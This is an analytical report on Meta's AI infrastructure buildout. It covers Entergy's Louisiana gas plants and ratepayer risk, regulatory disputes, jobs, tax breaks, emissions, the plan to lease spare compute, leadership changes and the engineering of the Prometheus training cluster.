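The Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, had opposed the application. Industrial electricity users had also opposed it, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *Louisiana Regulators Rush Approval of Entergy, Meta Gas-Powered Data Center Plan* (2025) that the commissioners voted before their administrative judge made a recommendation. The group estimated that the campus, at its original size, would use about three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

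Entergy also got an exemption from the usual competitive bidding, in which other companies could have offered cheaper power. It argued that a delay might lead Meta to build in another state, according to a Citigroup report described in Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta’s Biggest Data Center*. The risk was real because many states want data centers, but the threat was less credible by August 2025 because Meta had already started building in Louisiana.

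The commission judged the plants to be in the public interest but did not approve Meta's electricity contract. In Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), the commission's staff stated that they were neither approving nor recommending the contract. Entergy remains responsible for managing it prudently.

### Who pays if Meta leaves

A regulated utility recovers the cost of a power plant from its customers over the plant's life. Each year it charges them part of the original cost, plus a return on the part it has not yet recovered. Under the settlement, the three plants serve all of Entergy Louisiana's customers, so Entergy includes their cost in everyone's rates and uses Meta's payments to offset it. Meta will pay the plants' full annual revenue for 15 years, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Environmental groups move to block power supply*.

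Accounts of the contract's length differ. Blum also gives 15 years, in an article about all ten plants, but Phillip May, Entergy Louisiana's chief executive, referred in July 2026 to the "20-year term" of Meta's service agreement. The companies may have agreed on a longer term when they added the seven plants. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the project's opponents, puts the life of the first three plants at 30 years in *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*. By that estimate, the contract will end long before the plants wear out, whichever term is correct.

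As a simplified example of the money involved, suppose all ten plants cost $11 billion, start on the same day and lose value evenly over 30 years.

| Meta stops paying after | Cost not yet recovered | Who would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | about $9.5 billion | Meta, as far as its termination fee and guarantees go, then other customers |
| 15 years | $5.5 billion | other customers, if the contract has ended and no new large user takes the power |
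| 20 years | about $3.7 billion | other customers, if the contract has ended and no new large user takes the power |

A balance of $5.5 billion averages $5,000 per Entergy Louisiana customer, though factories would pay much more than households. The example understates Meta's contribution because Entergy earns its return on the unrecovered cost, which is highest in the early years. Over the first 15 years, Meta would pay half the construction cost but about three quarters of the total return.

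The remaining plants would also still be useful. When Entergy applied to build the first three, its long-term plan already included four other gas units between 2041 and 2044 for its ordinary customers. If Meta left in about 2043, the plants built for it could replace some of these units and supply power that customers needed anyway. This answers the critics convincingly for three plants but much less so for ten, because Entergy would have to find new uses for up to 7.5 gigawatts, more than Louisiana's ordinary growth is likely to absorb quickly.

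Meta is better protected than Entergy's customers if Meta changes its plans. It can leave the Hyperion buildings in 2033, but its electricity contract would continue. That contract includes minimum charges and is backed by a parent company's guarantee and credit insurance. If Meta ended the contract early, it would owe a termination fee, and Entergy would have to look for other uses for the power and ask the commission how to spend the fee.

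How well this works depends on the size of the fee and on who guarantees it. Earthjustice doubted that the guarantee still bound Meta after the joint venture took over the campus, because the new parent company has no assets of its own. In February 2026 the commission declined to open an inquiry, which could have settled the question by establishing which company had signed the guarantee.

Bills could also rise under the settlement. Entergy can set aside some of Meta's payments and use them later to hold down other customers' rates. If that money runs out and Entergy earns less than its allowed return, it may ask the commission to let it recover the shortfall "dollar-for-dollar", though the commission could refuse.

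Entergy expects the two agreements with Meta to save its customers about $2.65 billion over 20 years, because Meta will pay part of the company's fixed costs, such as repairs after storms. That averages about $120 per customer a year. Meta will also contribute $215 million to help people pay their bills and make homes more energy-efficient. Peterson said Meta had worked with Entergy so that "other consumers aren't paying our costs".

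That is not true of every cost. Earthjustice says all of Entergy's customers will pay more than half a billion dollars for transmission built solely for the data center. The settlement partly supports this. Meta pays for the substations and the lines that connect its campus, but Entergy can charge all customers for a 60-mile line between Mount Olive and Sarepta. Entergy says the new lines will make the whole grid more reliable. If Entergy's own savings estimate is right, customers will still save a lot overall, but the estimate assumes that Meta stays for 20 years.

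### The dispute over the seven additional plants

The commission handled the 2026 application under a new procedure for large projects, which Entergy calls the Lightning Amendment. On April 15 it voted 4–1 to fast-track the case and decide in December, according to WBRZ's *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments* (2026). The Alliance for Affordable Energy objected in *PSC sets process in motion to benefit monopoly utilities and Big Tech* that Entergy could skip the judge's recommendation on whether the project served the public. The Alliance puts the application at over $22 billion, about twice Blum's estimate for all ten gas plants, probably because the larger figure includes power lines and other equipment.

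Susan Stevens Miller, the lawyer who had asked the commission to investigate the joint venture, told the Louisiana Radio Network that the short timetable made it harder to analyze evidence and assess long-term effects. Entergy says the procedure supports large projects while keeping regulatory oversight. Speed matters because Entergy needs years to build a plant, but the case for skipping the judge's recommendation is weak when the commission had eight months to decide.

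Opponents also wanted to know how many jobs Meta would create and how much power it would need. An administrative judge recommended letting them subpoena this information, but the commissioners rejected the recommendation 3–1 on August 12 (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). The information was central to the case because power demand determines how many plants the campus needs, and jobs were Campbell's main reason for approving the first three. Some of the other evidence is also confidential, including parts of Burgess's testimony for the opponents, which has a separate public version (Burgess, 2026, *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Edward Burgess*).

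The day before that vote, Drew Hawkins of the Gulf States Newsroom, a public radio collaboration, reported in *Tracked changes* (2026) that Larry Hand, Entergy's vice president of regulatory and public affairs, had twice written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions. The motions supported the Meta project and another for the carmaker Hyundai. Regulators often ask companies for technical corrections, and the commissioners might have voted the same way without Hand's help. But they were supposed to judge Entergy's proposal independently, so the report makes their approval less reassuring.

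The dispute then spread to the courts. In October, *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (Arbaje, 2026) described a legal challenge over the undisclosed power demand and job projections. When landowners in Lincoln Parish did not agree to sell property rights for power lines to the campus, Entergy asked a court in November to make them give up those rights. *Entergy says Meta power lines serve 'public purpose'* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that Entergy defended the request by saying the lines serve a public purpose. That is easier to argue for lines that serve the whole grid than for a connection to one customer.

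Entergy had signed pipeline contracts for enough gas to supply ten new plants in Louisiana, Martucci (2026) reported in November in *Entergy sees progress on Arkansas data center deal, strong Q3 sales*. One of the plants for Meta had gone over its original budget, according to Hawkins (2026) in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*. If Meta pays the plants' full annual revenue, it will bear the extra cost at first, but a more expensive plant leaves other customers a larger balance to pay when the contract ends.

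On December 2, Hawkins (2026) reported in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* that opponents had asked a judge to stop the commission's December 16 vote on the seven plants. They argued that the commission had adopted the fast-track procedure without telling the public.

Shortly before the vote, Meta and Entergy made another offer. WBRZ's *Why Meta is agreeing to pay $331M* (2026) reported on December 7 that Meta would contribute nearly $331 million, about 18% of the price, toward Entergy's planned $1.8 billion purchase of Cottonwood, an existing gas plant in Texas. Louisiana regulators had warned that the purchase could raise household bills. Drew Marsh, chief executive of Entergy's parent company, conceded to analysts that Cottonwood "isn't the shiniest new plant out there" (Walton, 2026, *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant*).

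The 2025 settlement did not cover power plants or capacity that Entergy might buy to serve Meta, so the Cottonwood offer gives customers some new protection. It also suggests that the earlier agreements did not cover every cost that could reach customers' bills, as The Lens' *Meta hides data center info* argued in August.

### Jobs and tax exemptions

Meta expects Hyperion to support 7,500 construction jobs at the peak and about 1,000 permanent jobs. In March 2026, it raised its planned investment in El Paso from $1.5 billion to more than $10 billion, and it expects more than 300 permanent jobs there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026). The table shows the investment per permanent job.

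| Site and date of the plan | Investment | Permanent jobs | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, December 2024 | $10 billion | 500 | $20 million |
| Louisiana, July 2026 | more than $50 billion | about 1,000 | about $50 million |
| El Paso, March 2026 | more than $10 billion | more than 300 | about $33 million |
| El Paso, July 2026 | about $14 billion | more than 300 | about $47 million |

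Meta's investment in Louisiana grew fivefold while the number of permanent jobs doubled. A larger campus needs more buildings and machines, but not proportionally more guards, technicians and managers. The $50 billion investment probably leaves out most of the servers, since it comes to only $10 billion per gigawatt for 5 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's full cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, the campus would cost $190 billion, or $190 million per permanent job. *Meta’s $250B Louisiana Data Center Is the Most Expensive in U.S* (Mahoney, 2026) gives an even higher total in its headline.

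Investment per job is a poor measure of what a community gains or loses, because Meta is spending its own and its investors' money to get computing capacity. The public cost is the tax revenue that governments give up. According to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Commission rules Meta can withhold critical data center information*, Meta is receiving $3.3 billion in tax breaks for the Louisiana campus, or $3.3 million for each permanent job. Louisiana Economic Development expects another 1,900 indirect jobs, at suppliers and local businesses for example, which would lower the figure to about $1.1 million per job.

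The state agency says Meta pays tens of millions of dollars in taxes a year. Even at $90 million a year, Meta would need almost 37 years to pay as much as the exemptions are worth. Supporters can reply that Louisiana would have collected nothing if Meta had built elsewhere. The exemptions are worthwhile only if they changed Meta's decision and the campus brings in more revenue than it costs the state and parish to serve. The agency also recruited Meta, so its estimates of the benefits can't replace an independent study.

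Construction has brought more immediate gains. Meta has awarded more than $1.6 billion of contracts to Louisiana companies, and higher sales tax revenue has paid for record salary supplements for teachers and other school staff in Richland Parish. An average of 4,000 people working on the site for six years would do as much work as 1,000 permanent employees in 24 years. But many builders will leave when the work ends, and sales tax revenue from construction will fall. Mahoney also found that white and Black churches in the area saw the project very differently.

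Meta's national figures show a similar pattern. In its November 2025 pledge, Meta said its data center projects had supported over 30,000 skilled trade jobs and 5,000 operating jobs since 2010. The Louisiana campus alone would increase the number of operating jobs by a fifth. "Supported" is a loose term that can include jobs that would have existed without Meta.

The Louisiana campus will have about 200 permanent jobs per gigawatt of IT capacity, and the El Paso site will have at least 300 for its single gigawatt. At those rates, the 20 gigawatts that would meet Meta Compute's target for this decade would provide about 4,000 to 6,000 permanent jobs, fewer than a few large car factories provide.

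### Emissions

A combined-cycle plant emits roughly 0.37 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If Entergy ran all ten plants at an average of 80% of capacity, they would emit about 19 million tons a year, as much as roughly 4 million cars. Leaks from gas wells and pipelines would add to the effect on the climate. Entergy says it could later fit the seven additional plants with equipment to capture carbon or burn some hydrogen, but it has not committed to doing so.

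Meta has promised to add enough clean energy to the grid to match all the electricity the campus uses. In 2025 Entergy got permission to use a faster procedure to obtain up to 1,500 megawatts of solar power, and in 2026 Meta agreed to help fund up to 2,500 megawatts more. Because of nights and clouds, solar panels produce on average about a quarter of their maximum output. All 4,000 megawatts would supply an average of about 1,000 megawatts, less than a fifth of what the enlarged campus would use at full load.

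Meta would have to get the rest from other sources, such as nuclear plants or solar and wind farms in other states. Matching can reduce total emissions if Meta's money pays for clean plants that nobody would otherwise have built. It does not stop the gas plants from running at night, and people who live near them will still breathe their exhaust.

### Water and neighbors

Meta plans to return as much water to local watersheds as its Louisiana campus consumes. It also aims to be "water positive" by 2030, meaning it would restore more water than its operations use. New closed-loop cooling systems, which recirculate water, can reduce a site's consumption, but the gas plants that supply its electricity may need water too. Restoring a wetland several miles away also does little to help a household whose well has a problem.

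In September 2026, several homeowners near Meta's data center in Newton County, Georgia, east of Atlanta, sued Meta and other companies, alleging that the site's construction had tainted their water, according to Jackson and Hansen (2026) in *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water*. Jeff and Beverly Morris, who live across the road from the data center, have brown water and can use only one of their three bathrooms, as Potts (2026) reported in *They Retired Here for a Country Idyll. But Meta Had Other Plans*.

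The timing makes the families suspicious, but wells can also fail because of old pipes, drought or natural sediment. To show that Meta was responsible, the families would need evidence such as water tests from before and after construction, or a study of how groundwater moves between the site and their homes. If they are right, a more efficient cooling system would not have prevented the damage, because it happened during construction.

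## July to November 2026: the plan to sell spare capacity and the change of leaders

In October 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta could rent out computers if it built more than it needed. On July 1, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was developing a cloud business to do this. Sources told Bloomberg and CNBC that Meta would sell the capacity it did not use itself (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services*).

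Meta was considering two kinds of service, according to *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could sell access to AI models running on its machines, as Amazon does with Bedrock. Customers would pay for the models' answers without managing GPUs. Or it could rent out the GPUs themselves for customers to run their own models. That is the main business of CoreWeave and other "neoclouds", the smaller companies from which Meta itself rents capacity. *Meta reportedly wants to start its own cloud computing business* (Hale, 2026) named startups and other hyperscalers as possible customers. The plans were at an early stage and could still change.

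Meta Compute was almost six months old when Bloomberg reported the cloud plan, and its main work was building data centers for Meta's own use. Bloomberg placed the plan in "a new unit called Meta Compute", according to Stanciuc's summary, and some later articles used the name for the plan itself. Zuckerberg still used it for the data center program on July 29, when he described the El Paso joint venture as part of "our Meta Compute effort".

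### How investors reacted

Meta's shares had fallen by nearly 15% in 2026 before the report. On July 1 they rose by more than 10% during trading, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026), and closed 8.8% higher, according to Deutscher. The 6% rise cited in some coverage came on Friday, July 10, the day after Zuckerberg discussed the plan in public. Dina (2026), in *Meta's best week since 2024, explained by one word*, put that week's gain at 15% and credited the cloud plan. Meta also released new AI models around that time, so the plan may not explain all of the gain.

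CoreWeave's shares closed 13.9% lower on July 1, and those of Nebius, another neocloud, fell 17%. If Meta, an important customer of both, had capacity to spare, it might rent less from them and compete for their other customers.

It is unclear why Meta's own shares rose. Some investors may have expected the new business to be very profitable, while others may have already believed that Meta was building too much and been relieved that it might recover some of the money.

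### What Meta confirmed and what it launched

On July 9, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the sale of computing power and said it "makes sense", according to Dina's *Zuckerberg* (2026). About a week later, the New York Times reported that Meta was in preliminary talks to lease capacity to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with Meta's AI labs. Anthropic would pay more than $10 billion over two years in monthly installments, according to The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026).

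At $10 billion, the payments would average about $417 million a month. *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure of $1.25 billion a month for Anthropic's arrangement for SpaceX's Colossus data centers, three times as much. If a gigawatt rents for about $10 billion a year, Anthropic would get roughly half a gigawatt from Meta, or less if Meta charged more.

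*Meta is reportedly considering a multibillion-dollar data center deal with Anthropic* (Bell, 2026) said the lease would create a completely new business for Meta. Its five billion dollars a year would equal only about 2% of Meta's revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, and less than 4% of the capital expenditure Meta planned for the year.

Zuckerberg was more cautious when he spoke to investors on July 29. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he listed "potentially selling compute directly" as one of several things Meta might offer to large companies. He said Meta was getting many offers for its capacity "at a significant premium over what we paid for it", but he expected a significant portion of it to go to training models, the existing business and new products. Later that day, Susan Li told analysts that Meta was evaluating the offers and had no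 definite timeline (Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026)).

Meta moved faster to sell access to its models. By the time of the call, it had opened a public API for Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta Superintelligence Labs that can write software and operate a computer. It had also launched a platform where large companies can build automated agents to serve customers on WhatsApp. More than a million businesses were already using Meta's agents each week. *Meta's infrastructure chief Janardhan to step down after 17 years* (Quasim, 2026) refers to earlier coverage of an enterprise platform that Meta launched in September.

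Zuckerberg preferred this kind of sale because Meta expected a much higher margin on "selling intelligence", Fortune (2026) reported. He said it "would be foolish to basically just sell all of the compute" for a short-term profit. Suppose an hour of a GPU's time rents for $4, and the answers the GPU could produce in that hour would sell for $10. Meta would earn more by selling answers only if customers kept the GPU busy more than 40% of the time. Leasing is therefore safer for a company without popular models, because a tenant pays for every hour of the lease, whether or not it uses the machine.

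### Insurance against building too much

Supporters can present the plan as insurance, since overestimating demand would cost Meta less if it could rent out the surplus. How much less depends on the rent. The table uses Bernstein's one-gigawatt site, which costs $6.6 billion a year in depreciation and $1.3 billion in electricity. The table leaves out staff, financing and the cost of finding tenants.

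| What Meta does with a spare gigawatt | Result for the year |
|---|---|
| Rents it out for $15 billion | profit of $7.1 billion |
| Rents it out for $10 billion | profit of $2.1 billion |
| Rents it out for $5 billion | loss of $2.9 billion |
| Leaves it switched off | loss of $6.6 billion |

Even at half the assumed normal rent, a tenant would save Meta more than half of what it would lose on an idle site. In a bad market, Meta should accept almost any rent that covers the site's electricity and operating costs.

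The plan to sell spare capacity protects Meta well if its own AI fails to attract users, but poorly if the whole industry slumps. If people used other companies' AI instead of Meta's assistant, those companies would need more computers and would probably pay a good price for Meta's. Anthropic's interest is an example of such demand. If demand for AI fell everywhere, rents would fall too.

The high prices of 2026 may not last either. On the follow-up call, Michael Nathanson of the research firm MoffettNathanson asked Li whether the limits on supply would ease for everyone after 2027 if they eased for Meta, and whether she expected companies to overbuild. Li said that Meta could see good uses for the capacity it was building in 2026 and 2027, but that its view of 2028 and beyond was less clear, so it was keeping those later plans flexible. She did not predict what would happen to prices. Scarcity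 is keeping prices high now, when Meta says it has the least capacity to spare, and they could fall by the time Meta needs to sell.

### Does Meta have more than it needs?

Critics can also read the plan as an admission that Meta lacks good uses for all its computers, since it would otherwise have none to sell. The first reports described the capacity as "excess". Some of the products meant to use it also did not exist yet. Fortune noted in July that Meta had not released the personal assistant Zuckerberg described, which would work around the clock on its user's health, finances and relationships. By November, Meta had an AI agent called Muse and was extending it to smartwatches, according to a headline carried by EconoTimes. That is some progress, but it doesn't show how much computing Muse's users need.

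Li contradicted this reading. She said Meta was "supply constrained" and expected to remain so for the foreseeable future, and that it would serve its own training and inference first. Meta's behavior supports her, although a finance chief has an obvious interest in saying this while investors worry about overspending. Meta was still signing contracts to rent capacity from cloud providers, which few companies would do if they already had too much. Li said the contracts were meant to bring in more computing quickly in 2026 and 2027.

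Meta could also use more computing in its existing business. In the second quarter, better models of users' interests and related improvements to its ad systems raised clicks on ads by 8.3% and conversions on Facebook by 15.7%, according to Li. Advertising revenue grew 27% to $59.4 billion. AI was therefore helping to sell ads, but these figures don't separate the effect of additional machines from that of better software.

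Meta could also have a surplus and a shortage at the same time. Spare AMD GPUs may not help researchers who are waiting for Nvidia ones. A training cluster might be free for weeks between two large jobs, but that would be of little use to a product that needs computers every day. In such cases, it would be sensible for Meta to rent out one kind of capacity while paying for another, and "excess" would mean capacity that didn't match Meta's needs rather than too much capacity in total.

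Even without a surplus, Meta can profit by renting out a GPU that its own staff have a use for, if an outside company offers enough. Suppose a GPU costs Meta $2 an hour and the least valuable internal job running on it is worth $3 an hour. If a tenant offers $5, Meta gains by postponing that job. Zuckerberg described the offers as a "significant premium" over what Meta had paid, and Li described the same offers as "multiples" of it. Meta's willingness to sell some capacity at prices like that is weak evidence that it has built too much.

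Zuckerberg hinted at a way to make such choices. He expected Meta to charge businesses for results, as it does with many ads, and said this would eventually allow "an efficient auction over our compute". Uses of Meta's GPUs would in effect compete on how much money they brought in. It would still be hard to compare an internal research project with renting the capacity to a customer, since research may earn nothing for years and then a great deal.

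The most direct evidence of a surplus would be idle GPUs at Meta and short waits for the researchers who use them. Outsiders can look for indirect signs. If Meta leased out large amounts of capacity while letting its own rental contracts expire and cutting its chip orders, the critics would probably be right. If it kept renting capacity and ordering chips, and customers paid well above its costs, insurance or a simple wish to profit from high prices would be more likely explanations.

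The length of the leases matters too. A tenant that left after two years, as Anthropic might, would return machines that Meta could still use in its own products. A ten-year lease on a new site would suggest that Meta did not expect to need the site itself. For 2026 and 2027, the evidence clearly supports Li, because Meta was paying other companies for capacity. The evidence is much weaker for later years, when the largest sites are due to open.

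### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google have that Meta doesn't

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud dominate the market Meta would enter, and they sell much more than computing power. A bank that uses one of them may also keep its databases there, control its employees' access through the same system and rely on the provider's engineers for help at any hour. Moving all of that is slow and expensive, so the bank will often buy its AI from the same provider.

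Meta would need salespeople who know large companies, support staff, billing systems, and software that keeps customers' data separate. It has run enormous data centers for years, but almost entirely for itself. Zuckerberg conceded that selling to businesses would require "a different muscle than we've historically had" (quoted in Kanchwala, *Meta Earnings*). Dina pointed out that cloud computing has lower margins than Meta's usual business. The title of a column in the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch, *Metaがクラウド外販事業に進出？* (2026), suggested that Meta was counting its profits too early.

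These gaps matter far less to a customer like Anthropic, which has its own engineers, models and users and mostly needs GPUs, electricity and a fast network from Meta. Meta could serve a few tenants of that size with a small sales staff. To compete with Bedrock, it would have to win thousands of ordinary companies, which want the databases, security tools and support. Meta already sells ads to millions of businesses, which gives it a way to offer them customer service agents, but the person who buys a company's ads rarely chooses its cloud provider.

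Meta's models are another weakness. Bedrock customers can choose among models from several developers, while Meta's API began with Muse Spark. Li also listed "third-party AI token costs" among the main reasons Meta's expenses had grown. Developers charge for AI by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, so Meta was spending heavily on other companies' models while trying to sell its own.

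When Nathanson asked what advantages Meta would have in a crowded field, Li talked about cost. She said Meta was matching different chips to different tasks and looking for cheaper ways to produce energy. That is a reasonable strategy for renting out plain computing, where price matters most. But Meta would have to beat Google and Amazon, which also design their own chips and buy electricity on a very large scale.

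Deutscher suggested that Meta might offer customers its own MTIA chips as well as GPUs. Meta introduced the MTIA 300 in March 2026 and planned to start using a chip about eight times faster in 2027. These chips would be harder to rent out than Nvidia's because of the extra software work. Meta also agreed to buy AI chips from Google, so a cloud business would compete with one of its suppliers. Deutscher thought it unclear how that would affect the partnership.

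### Brown, Janardhan and the new leadership

Dave Brown joined Meta in July 2026 as vice president of infrastructure. He had spent nearly 19 years at Amazon and was a senior vice president at AWS. On November 11, Santosh Janardhan, who had led the technical side of Meta Compute since January, told employees in a memo that he would hand his responsibilities to Brown. Bloomberg first reported the change, and CNBC obtained the memo.

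Janardhan wrote that it was the right time to "pass the baton", according to Quasim. He linked the timing to the "next set of choices about our priorities", which Brown would shape, and praised Brown's experience running dependable infrastructure for many kinds of work. Janardhan gave no more specific reason for leaving. He will help with the handover through the first quarter of 2027, and Meta said he was moving into an advisory role on Meta Compute.

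Few people have rented out computers on a larger scale than Brown did at AWS, and that experience would be just as useful to Meta whether or not it rented computers to other companies. Hundreds of thousands of GPUs that work together need the same careful operation for Meta's researchers as for paying customers, so the appointment is not evidence that Meta has decided to go ahead with the cloud business.

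The leadership of Meta Compute had also changed by the time of the memo, although the exact date is unclear. News reports described it differently over the year:

| Date | Who led Meta Compute |
|---|---|
| January 12 | Janardhan for the technical side and Daniel Gross for long-term planning |
| July 1 | Janardhan, alongside Gross and Dina Powell McCormick |
| November 11–12 | Powell McCormick, with Gross as technical leader |

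Powell McCormick, Meta's president, appears to have taken the lead between July and early November. The shift may have been less sudden than the reports suggest, since she was already responsible for finding capital and government partners in January, and Bloomberg counted her among the leaders in July. Brown will oversee infrastructure operations within the organization, according to EconoTimes.

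Gross's role seems to have changed as well. If "technical leader" is an accurate title, he has moved from planning closer to engineering, but Brown is taking over running the infrastructure day to day. It is unclear which of them will decide on chip designs, or who will do the long-range planning that Gross's group was set up to do.

The new arrangement could make it clearer who is accountable. If Powell McCormick has authority over both planning and operations, she can settle disputes that previously only Zuckerberg could. Her background in finance and government suits an organization that must raise tens of billions of dollars from outside investors and negotiate with utilities and states. Her background is not in engineering, so she will depend on Gross and Brown to tell her whether the machines work.

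## October 2026: the Prometheus cluster and the capacity built so far

On October 19, 2026, about three weeks before Janardhan announced the handover, Meta published some evidence of how well its machines work. In an article for other engineers, Lee and colleagues described Prometheus, the company's cluster in New Albany, Ohio. Two years earlier, the site was an ordinary data center that handled web traffic. Meta is converting it in phases to train its most advanced models.

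The first phase is complete. Meta used it to train its Muse models, including Muse Wonder, which Meta intends for agents that carry out personal and professional tasks. Prometheus has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Meta is working toward about one million.

### Old buildings, new buildings and tents

Prometheus combines traditional data centers, large weatherproof tents that Meta calls "rapid deployment structures", and buildings designed for AI. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) counted 27 data centers on six campuses. Five of the campuses are within 6 kilometers of each other, and the sixth is 75 to 80 kilometers away.

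A tent takes about three months to build, according to *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* (Morales, 2026). The tents use prefabricated power and cooling modules and have no backup diesel generators, which Data Centre Magazine (2026) called a trade-off between speed and traditional redundancy. The trade-off makes more sense for training than for running Facebook, because a training job can resume from a saved copy after a power failure, while users of a social network would notice the outage at once.

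### Why Meta splits 72 GPUs between two racks

Prometheus uses two generations of Nvidia systems, and a third, Vera Rubin, will arrive soon. Nvidia's standard design for the GB200, the older of the two in use, puts 72 GPUs in one rack. Meta puts 36 in each of two racks and connects the racks with cables, so all 72 still act as one processor.

The reason is that Meta wanted each GPU to have a connection of 800 gigabits per second to the rest of the cluster. Nvidia's design provides 400, with one Grace CPU for every two GPUs. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Grace CPU can't handle enough network cards to give two GPUs 800 each. Meta therefore gave every GPU its own CPU, which doubled the number of CPUs it needed and spread the system over a second rack.

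Ardestani and the other Meta engineers describe a cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs in five older buildings with about 30 megawatts each. The cluster is part of a one-gigawatt project, probably Prometheus. Meta expected the cluster to join that project, so it designed the racks for the faster connection, because when more GPUs work on one job, a larger share of their traffic has to leave the rack.

### The network between the buildings

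Three levels of switches connect the racks within a local network. To join these networks across buildings and campuses, Meta added a layer of larger switches that it calls backend aggregation. The links between two regions can carry 16 to 48 petabits (16 to 48 million gigabits) per second, according to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026).

Even that is less than the roughly 66 petabits per second that 83,000 GPUs could send at 800 gigabits per second each. Meta typically provides one unit of outgoing capacity for every 4.5 that a local network could use, which would leave about 15 petabits per second. Its software must therefore keep most of the traffic local.

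Distance causes a delay that faster equipment can't remove. According to Kan and colleagues, a signal takes 1 to 10 microseconds within a local network, but at least 500 over 100 kilometers of fiber. In 500 microseconds, a GPU that does a quadrillion calculations a second could do 500 billion. If it has to wait for distant GPUs at every step of training, it wastes much of its capacity.

Lee's team wrote in Meta's article that at full scale the million GPUs would all be "functioning in lockstep". Kan's team disagreed and expected Meta to keep pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, within one region. Meta could spread reinforcement learning much more widely. In that later stage, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever leads to success. Many copies of the model can work independently, so they don't need to exchange results at every step.

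Their account is more convincing for the campus 75 to 80 kilometers away, where the delay is physically unavoidable. It is less convincing for the five campuses that are close together, where a signal needs only about 30 microseconds to cross the 6 kilometers. The limit will matter more as Meta connects its other large sites, which can be up to 2,000 kilometers apart. A signal would take at least 10,000 microseconds to travel that far.

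### Cooling the racks

A GB200 can draw up to 1.2 kilowatts, about as much as a small electric heater, and 36 of them share a rack. Fans alone can't remove that much heat from such a small space. In closed-loop liquid cooling, a pump pushes coolant through metal plates attached to the chips. The warmed liquid flows to a heat exchanger, releases its heat and returns to the chips. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) presents the method as a way to run AI more efficiently.

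The older buildings have no pipes to supply the racks with chilled water, so Meta places two cooling racks beside each rack of GPUs. The cooling racks pump liquid through the computers and release the heat into the room's air, and the building's ordinary cooling system removes it. A group of 72 GPUs takes up six racks, four of which contain only cooling equipment. The arrangement uses a lot of floor space, but it let Meta install modern GPUs without rebuilding the whole cooling system.

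Network equipment now produces enough heat to need liquid cooling as well. At an industry conference in October, Meta presented its first liquid-cooled network rack (IcePack) and a switch that handles 102.4 terabits per second (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026, *OCP Summit 2026*). The switch could carry the full traffic of 128 GPUs at 800 gigabits per second each.

### Slower GPUs, but more of them

Meta's engineers consider electricity a tighter limit than the supply of chips, so they aim to get as much training as possible from a fixed amount of power. Ardestani and colleagues found that the cluster as a whole would do the most work if Meta limited each GPU to about 80% of its maximum power, or 960 watts.

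The cluster's 150 megawatts come to about 1,800 watts per GPU, including CPUs, network and other equipment. If each GPU drew its full 1,200 watts and everything else stayed the same, the site could power only about 73,000 GPUs instead of 83,000. The power limit is worthwhile if it slows each GPU by less than about 12%. The slowdown is usually smaller than that, because a GPU spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other GPUs, and extra power doesn't shorten those waits. Memory speed stays the same down to 1,000 watts but falls by 15% at 800 watts.

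The engineers also found spare capacity in the power system. Meta used to allow 2.5 megawatts of computers on each main switchboard, and it planned for 2.7 in this cluster. When part of the system approaches its limit, Meta slows all the GPUs on that part equally, because if it slowed only a few, the others would have to wait for them.

### Goodput and interruptions

Because one fault can stop a whole training job, engineers measure goodput, the share of a run's time that produces useful progress. According to Lee and colleagues, Meta achieved more than 85% goodput when pre-training Muse Wonder and more than 90% during its reinforcement learning. The second figure is probably higher because a fault in one copy of the model doesn't have to stop the others.

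During these runs, Meta had one interruption about every 47,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so at this rate a single GPU would run for more than five years between interruptions. Meta has since raised the average to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, partly by fixing firmware, the basic software built into the hardware.

If the rates of stops per GPU-hour hold at larger scale, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes at the earlier rate and every 32 minutes at the later one.

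An older run suggests that the interruption rate per GPU has changed little in two years. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs, according to TweakTown, and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one for every 45,600 GPU-hours. Of these, 47 were planned. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unplanned stops, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35, according to figures collected by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. If Meta's figure for Muse Wonder leaves out planned stops, it should be compared with one unplanned stop for every 50,700 GPU-hours, which is slightly better than the first Muse Wonder figure. Keeping the rate steady is an achievement, because Meta's hardware has become much more powerful and complicated, but larger clusters will still be interrupted more often unless the rate per GPU falls.

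### How checkpoints limit the loss

Meta regularly saves copies of the model's state, called checkpoints, and after a fault the job resumes from the latest one. Without checkpoints, each interruption would send the job back to the beginning, and a run of several weeks would never finish.

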